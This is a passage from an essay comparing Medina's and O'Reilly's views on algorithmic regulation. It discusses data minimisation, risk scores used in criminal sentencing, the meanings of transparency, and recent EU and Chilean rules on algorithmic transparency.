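O'Reilly saw the same danger but proposed a different rule. In his chapter for *Beyond Transparency*, he accepts that algorithmic regulation gives regulators more power, and warns of "mission creep", in which officials find new uses for data they already hold. He still thinks governments should collect the data, under strict safeguards against using them beyond the original purpose. He calls for a "strenuous discussion" of what people give up and gain, and says government is no different from business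 in this respect. One difference is that customers who dislike a company's terms can often go elsewhere, while few people can decline to deal with the tax office.

When O'Reilly discusses a particular case, he comes somewhat closer to Medina's view. A system that checks drivers' speed also tracks their location, but he says it need not store the location of anyone who keeps to the limit. Cybersyn's software treated normal figures in much the same way. O'Reilly's alternative is to make the location data anonymous and use them for traffic control. This protects drivers less, because a trail that leaves the same house every morning and returns every evening is fairly easy to connect with a name.

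Medina's main example is openPDS, a system announced by MIT in 2014 that keeps all the data from a person's devices in one place. Applications normally collect data themselves, often more than their service requires, and users have little control over what the applications do with it. With openPDS, an application has to query the personal store, which returns only what the service needs. Medina reports that one of the designers gave the example of Pandora, a music service that needs the last ten songs someone played to recommend another, but not everything they have ever played.

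This is closer to O'Reilly's rule than to Medina's, since openPDS restricts how data is used without reducing how much the store holds. It is stronger than his rule because software enforces the restriction. But somebody still has to decide what an application needs, just as somebody had to set the mill's normal range, and a company that makes money from data is likely to define its needs broadly. A single store of everything is also an obvious target for thieves.

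Both authors discuss the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose conduct is a hard test for either rule. The agency collected phone metadata in bulk, such as who called whom and when, to identify terrorists. Loeber calls Big Data a product of a society oriented towards profit, but the NSA was not selling anything. Asking what data the task needed might not have stopped the collection, because an agency looking for unknown terrorists can't tell in advance whose calls will matter, and so can answer that it needs everybody's records.

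O'Reilly's safeguards would have come under pressure as well. He reports that the NSA gathered data on Americans to fight terrorism overseas, and that other agencies then asked for it to use in domestic cases, including copyright infringement. These requests don't show that the data was misused, since the NSA could refuse them. But O'Reilly admits that outsiders find it especially hard to oversee an agency that can plead national security, so they might never learn which requests it had granted.

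A review group appointed by President Obama recommended that the government stop storing the phone records in bulk. The phone companies would keep them, and officials would get specific records only after showing a need and obtaining a court order. Medina thinks a similar approach could apply to private companies. Like openPDS, the group's plan doesn't eliminate the data, but it takes the decision about access away from the agency that wants them. Cybersyn had no such outside check. Engineers working for the government set the ranges and recovery periods, so the government could have changed the limits whenever it liked.

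Restricting how a government uses data can also prevent beneficial uses, as one of O'Reilly's own examples suggests. The New York analysis that led fire and building inspectors to cooperate presumably relied on data that the city had gathered, at least in part, for other reasons. A strict ban on new uses could have prevented it. An official who asked in advance what data fire prevention required might not have thought of apartment conversions. One solution is to require approval from somebody outside the agency for any new use. The fire inspectors could have made their case easily, while the agencies pursuing copyright infringement would have found it much harder.

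Neither rule is enough alone, because even data that a government plainly needs can be dangerous. Chilean officials had good reason to ask for attendance figures, which they treated as a sign of how satisfied workers were. During a strike, the same figures could have shown which plants had stopped work, and officials might have used this to send help or to punish the workers. Medina's question would not exclude these figures, so only a restriction on their use could prevent the punishment.

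Restrictions on the use of data last only as long as somebody enforces them, and Loeber warns that neither a democratic society nor a socialist government guarantees responsible handling of stored data. If Allende's ministers had written strict rules on the use of factory data, the officers who seized power in September 1973 could have ignored them, but they could not have searched records that nobody had collected.

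## Open algorithms, democratic control and the comparison with law

A government that collects only the data it needs may still use them in ways outsiders can't follow. In her fourth lesson, Medina argues that people should be able to see how algorithmic systems work and have some control over them. Facebook users know little about how the company chooses the posts they see, and most people have only a general idea of what goes into their credit score. Medina is more troubled by similar methods in criminal courts, where a score can affect how long somebody spends in prison.

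### Risk scores in criminal sentencing

Medina takes this example from the legal scholar Sonja Starr. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, counted at least twenty American states whose courts used statistical predictions of reoffending in some or all of their sentencing. Virginia was the first, in 1994. Criminologists study past offenders to find which characteristics were associated with reoffending. Designers then give each characteristic points, and a defendant's total is the risk score. Besides the criminal record, most scores count age, gender, marital status, employment and education. Some also count the crime rate in the defendant's neighbourhood or whether the defendant's parents had criminal records.

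Almost none of these scores include race as a factor, which most experts think would be unconstitutional. But Medina, following Starr, warns that scores based on income or living in a city may still lead to longer sentences for some racial groups. She compares this to redlining, in which American lenders used to refuse mortgages in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

Missouri's scale runs from −8, the worst score, to 7. An unemployed defendant who dropped out of high school scores three points lower than an employed graduate, and a defendant under 22 scores three points lower than one over 45. If a 50-year-old employed graduate scores 4, which Missouri rates "good", a 20-year-old unemployed dropout with the same criminal record scores −2, or "below average". A previous prison term lowers the score by only one point, and the type and severity of the current crime don't affect it.

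Starr argues that this is almost certainly unconstitutional. In cases about gender and about poor defendants, the Supreme Court has held that generalisations about a group, even if accurate on average, do not justify treating its members differently. The scores may estimate a group's average rate of reoffending fairly well, but they predict whether any one person will reoffend only modestly better than chance. They also do not estimate how a longer or shorter sentence would change the risk.

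Supporters of risk scores reply that judges already guess at risk, and that a score could identify people who can safely stay out of prison. Starr ran a small experiment to see whether a score does more than replace that guess. Participants read about two fictional defendants who had committed slightly different versions of the same crime, and half also saw risk scores. Those who saw the scores gave the longer sentence to the riskier defendant, although the facts suggested he was less to blame, while the others gave it to the more blameworthy one. Starr admits that judges in real cases might act differently, but the result suggests that a score can shift attention from what defendants deserve to how dangerous they seem.

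### What workers could learn from a factory model

Medina contrasts these scores with Beer's plan for workers to build Cybersyn's factory models. In her view, workers who had built a model could understand how the system regulated their factory, a benefit Beer did not mention. A dyer who had helped draw the flow chart of the imaginary textile mill would know why the mill reported attendance and not accidents, and what officials in Santiago would see on a bad day.

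Medina writes that this opened the computer's "black box" only "theoretically", because the coup ended the project. But engineers had often bypassed the workers while Allende was still in power, so the coup is only part of the explanation.

Even if the engineers had followed the plan, it would have had limits. The flow chart showed what the system measured but not how the statistical software made its forecasts, so the dyer might not have understood why a week of normal figures had produced a warning. Understanding the forecast would not have given the dyer any power to change it. Medina therefore asks for "democratic control" as well as transparency. She cites Lawrence Lessig's idea that "code is law", meaning that software can govern people's behavior much as legal rules can, and concludes that engineers and programmers should not be the only ones to decide what such code does.

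### Four meanings of transparency

Aula and Erkkilä (2024) call the relationship between transparency and accountability "far from simple", though calls for transparency often assume that it will make the people who run a system answerable for it. They note that the word "transparency" has democratic, economic and, more recently, technical meanings. Someone who asks for transparency about a sentencing score could want to see the code, understand the model, contest a decision, or help decide whether courts should adopt the score at all.

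People often cannot see the code. The most popular criminal risk score among states without their own is the Level of Services Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a commercial product. Its owner does not publish the full version, though a public sample report lists some of the factors. *Of Algorithms and Criminal Risk*, an article in the magazine Undark, reports that in some cases nobody knows how such tools work because a company owns them. A formal request for the code may not help, because federal agencies can refuse to release outside companies' trade secrets, according to the Tow Center, a journalism research centre. Some government code is also so old that it may not run without equally old hardware.

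People can understand Missouri's score without the code, because anyone with the table can add up the points. Starr took the points from an article by Michael Wolff, who chaired the state's sentencing commission. Finding out why a factor has the weight it does is harder, since the points only roughly approximate the statistics behind them. The LSI-R is harder to understand because an evaluator has to judge such things as a defendant's attitudes and use of free time. Even with the complete code, a defendant might not learn why the evaluator gave a poor mark.

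A defendant can contest a score by correcting mistakes in the record, for example by producing a payslip if the court has wrongly listed them as unemployed. But a twenty-year-old dropout cannot dispute their age or schooling, and can only ask the judge to give the score less weight. Errors in the software are a further problem. Naked Capitalism's *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson* (2014), a blog post replying to O'Reilly, objects that nobody can appeal against closed software because nobody can look for the bugs. That is slightly overstated, because a person can sometimes show that a result is absurd without knowing its cause, but proving that the formula itself is wrong would be very difficult.

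Even if Missouri published everything about its score and corrected every mistake in the records, defendants would still lose points for having left school early. Starr objects to this penalty, and she could do so in detail because the points were public. Removing it would require changing the score or ending its use, which a defendant cannot do by disputing a record. This is the best reason for Medina's demand for democratic control.

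### O'Reilly's case for judging by results

O'Reilly was less worried about hidden rules. He wrote in *Beyond Transparency* that Google keeps many details of its search algorithms secret so that spammers cannot exploit them, and that credit card companies do the same with fraud detection. He thought outsiders could still hold Google to account. Users can see whether its results are good, and competitors can build a search engine from the same public web pages. Google also has tens of thousands of people run searches and report whether they found what they wanted.

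O'Reilly wanted governments to make similar checks wherever possible. He also wanted the data behind decisions to be auditable and, whenever possible, open to the public.

In a 2016 essay, O'Reilly proposed four tests for trusting an algorithm whose rules are hidden. Its makers should say what outcome they want, in a way that outsiders can verify. Success should be measurable. The makers' goals should match those of the people who use the algorithm, and the algorithm should lead to better decisions in the long term. An autopilot does well on most of these tests. Passengers cannot read its software, but they agree that the plane should not crash, and investigators study every failure.

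O'Reilly thought many government regulations do worse. A Lyft driver who took him from Newark Airport to Manhattan was not licensed to pick up a passenger there for the trip back, and O'Reilly could find no public purpose for this rule.

In McKinsey's interview *Opening up open data*, he called secrecy a fairly weak form of security, because the strongest security protocols remain safe even when people know how they work. He accepted that some secrecy can be a reasonable trade-off, but said that in other areas "we really need to know how this works". He did not name those areas, though criminal sentencing would be an obvious candidate.

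Gaming is certainly less of a danger in sentencing than in spam filtering. Defendants cannot change their age or their parents, and if people found jobs to improve their scores, the state would presumably welcome it. Secrecy is easier to defend for questions about attitudes, since a defendant who knew the best answers could rehearse them. Cybersyn had a similar weakness, because a manager who knew that the software issued an alert when attendance fell below 90 per cent could have falsely reported 91 per cent.

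Results are also harder to judge in a court than on a search engine. Officials can count how many released prisoners reoffend, but they cannot find out whether someone they kept in prison would have committed a crime if released. O'Reilly's test about matching goals also depends on who counts as the user, since the judge uses the score but the defendant has to live with the result. A score could therefore pass all four tests from the court's point of view and still be unfair to the people it describes.

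### Making algorithms more like law

Medina ends her essay by proposing that people should perhaps look for ways to make algorithms function more like law, instead of making law behave more like an algorithm, as she says O'Reilly suggested. Her summary is broader than his claim, because O'Reilly wanted only the detailed regulations to change constantly, as code does, while the laws above them set lasting "goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits". Under this arrangement, a legislature could forbid courts to count unemployment against a defendant, and a commission could then revise the remaining points whenever the evidence changed.

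They still disagree about how much freedom officials should have over the details. O'Reilly's model was Google, which in 2011 changed its rules to downgrade "content farms", sites full of cheaply produced articles written to attract searches. Many of the companies that ran them went out of business, and O'Reilly thought they deserved to. If a government agency ruined a company by changing a formula, the owners would expect notice, reasons and a chance to appeal. Missouri's penalty for leaving school is such a detail, but it may matter more to a defendant than the broad goal of reducing crime.

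Medina describes law as something people have developed over time through the democratic process. She wants similar attention paid to how people develop and adopt algorithms. She also wants organisations that can keep the collection and use of data from infringing civil rights, but leaves the details to later research. For example, a legislature might debate and publish the factors in a sentencing score before any court used them. An independent body could then compare the results for different groups and suspend the score if it found a serious problem. Courts could strike out any factor that violated a defendant's rights.

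Some American states had already done part of this. Kentucky's legislature passed a law requiring judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing. When a defendant in Indiana challenged the LSI-R, the state's supreme court upheld and enthusiastically endorsed its use, even though the tool, according to its manual, "was never designed to assist in establishing a just penalty". A lawlike process gave opponents a way to object, but they lost. Majorities may also care little about fairness to defendants, because few voters expect to be charged with a crime. Protection for individual rights is therefore probably the most important part of Medina's proposal.

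O'Reilly's complaints about law also count against the comparison. He noted that President Obama's healthcare bill ran to nearly two thousand pages, while the 1956 bill that created the interstate highways needed only twenty-nine. Hardly anyone can read a public law that long, but a lawyer or a journalist can study it and explain it to others, which they cannot do with a trade secret. Law's slowness matters more for some systems than for others. A spam filter has to change within days, but Virginia had been using risk scores for twenty years when Starr's article appeared, and a few months of public hearings beforehand would have done little harm.

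Deep learning, in which software works out its own rules from large amounts of data, raises a harder objection. O'Reilly noted in 2016 that even the creators of such systems may be unable to understand them. Publishing all the numbers inside one would not give the public something it could read like a statute. The scores that Starr described do not have this problem because they are simple sums. Where the public cannot see them, the reason is commercial.

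For learned models, lawmakers would have to regulate what surrounds the model, such as the data it may use, the tests it has to pass and who can overturn its decisions. The legal system already treats judges somewhat like this. A higher court can't inspect a judge's brain, but it can read the judge's reasons and reverse the decision. O'Reilly's tests would be useful because people can measure results without reading the model.

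### Transparency rules in 2026

Some of the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act already apply, but the EU has postponed the more demanding ones. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and those who make deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial. Duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, including some by police and courts, will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The campaign group EDRi opposed the changes and said in *AI Omnibus deal* that they also weakened public transparency. For now, people in Europe can expect to learn that an AI system is involved, but not necessarily how it reached its result. A simple table of points like Missouri's may not count as AI under the Act.

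Chile's rules cover more kinds of system but are weaker. In August 2024 the Consejo para la Transparencia (2024), the public body that oversees access to government information, issued recommendations on algorithmic transparency. They apply to any computer system that helps an official make a decision or replaces the official, which might have included some of Cybersyn's alerts. The Consejo recommends that agencies publish clear information about systems that affect fundamental rights or access to benefits and services, and update it at least monthly. Adoption is voluntary, as Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Consejo para la Transparencia lanza guía para fortalecer la transparencia* (2025) reported.

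Chile also has a public register of government algorithms, run by the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. It grew out of a survey that the university and the Council began in 2021, according to their account, published by OECD OPSI, an observatory of innovation in government. *A state of the art report of algorithmic transparency instruments* (2024) maps such registers around the world. It distinguishes supply-based transparency, where officials publish information without being asked, from demand-based transparency, where somebody has to request it.

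The Council tested both in September 2025, and neither worked well. Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) reports that ten central agencies had set up an algorithmic transparency page, but only three had published anything about their systems there. The Council also posed as a member of the public and requested records from eighteen agencies, chosen partly from the university's register. It found failures in six cases. The science ministry had no documents on one system because the team that developed it had left office in March 2022. Nine agencies confirmed that they were using such systems, and six of those had no transparency page.

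Some of these problems are easier to solve before a government buys a system than afterwards. In 2022, Chile's procurement office issued standard contract terms that let agencies ask for an independent audit of an algorithm. In 2023, it advised them to require suppliers to explain, in terms the agency can understand, how a system reaches its results. Such terms could keep a court from buying a score that nobody there can explain. Courts can also order governments to open their algorithms. The Council mentions that Spanish courts did so with Bosco, which allocates state help with electricity bills.

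Chile does not yet have the kind of oversight body for data that Medina had in mind. Its new data protection law provides for an agency that should have been operating by 1 June 2026, but Marusic (2026), in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, reported in August that the agency did not exist yet. In November Congress postponed the law's start from 1 December 2026 to 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026).

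Chile's school admission system, which the Council describes in its evaluation, is the country's closest example of an algorithm that works like law. A statute reformed admissions to state-funded schools, and families now apply through a single website. When a school has too many applicants, the system applies the priorities set by law and then gives each child a random number. Parents can understand a lottery without seeing any code, but many still dislike it, and Congress has pressed for an alternative to the random draw.
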